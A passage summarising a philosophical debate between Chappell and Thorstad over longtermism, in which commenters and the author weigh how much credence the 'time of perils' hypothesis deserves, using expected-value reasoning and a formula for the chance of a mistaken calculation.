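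Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was correcting an inference from "probably false" to "doesn't matter", which he found in Thorstad's earlier paper, not trying to persuade anyone that the right figure was 1%. He also denied that longtermists have a special burden of proof, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. To him, confidence that humanity will never achieve lasting safety seems to need just as much defense.

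Others in the discussion responded to the comparison with carols. One called it unfair because the time of perils is far less specific and most people want to avoid disaster, so they may work to bring about lasting safety. Another pointed out that an expected value is a sum over every possibility, so one large term doesn't settle the total until someone has looked for equally large terms with the opposite sign. A third imagined asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. If 60% choose the correct exponent of −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200, averaging their answers gives an absurd −45.2, so giving every model substantial credence can do more harm than ignoring the bad ones.

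Chappell is right about the inference, and Thorstad is right that 1% is a substantial claim. The formula for a possible mistake helps show how the two hypotheses they discuss differ. Suppose someone calculates that the time of perils has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. If there is one chance in 1,000 that her reasoning is wrong, and the hypothesis would then deserve a probability of one in 1,000, she should raise her figure to one in a million. The chance of a mistake gives her no similar reason to raise the probability of the carols, because nobody has more reason to expect them than countless other futures, just as nobody has a reason to think the lottery is fixed for Bob. But one in a million is still 10,000 times smaller than 1%, so a longtermist who wants to use 1% has to argue for it.
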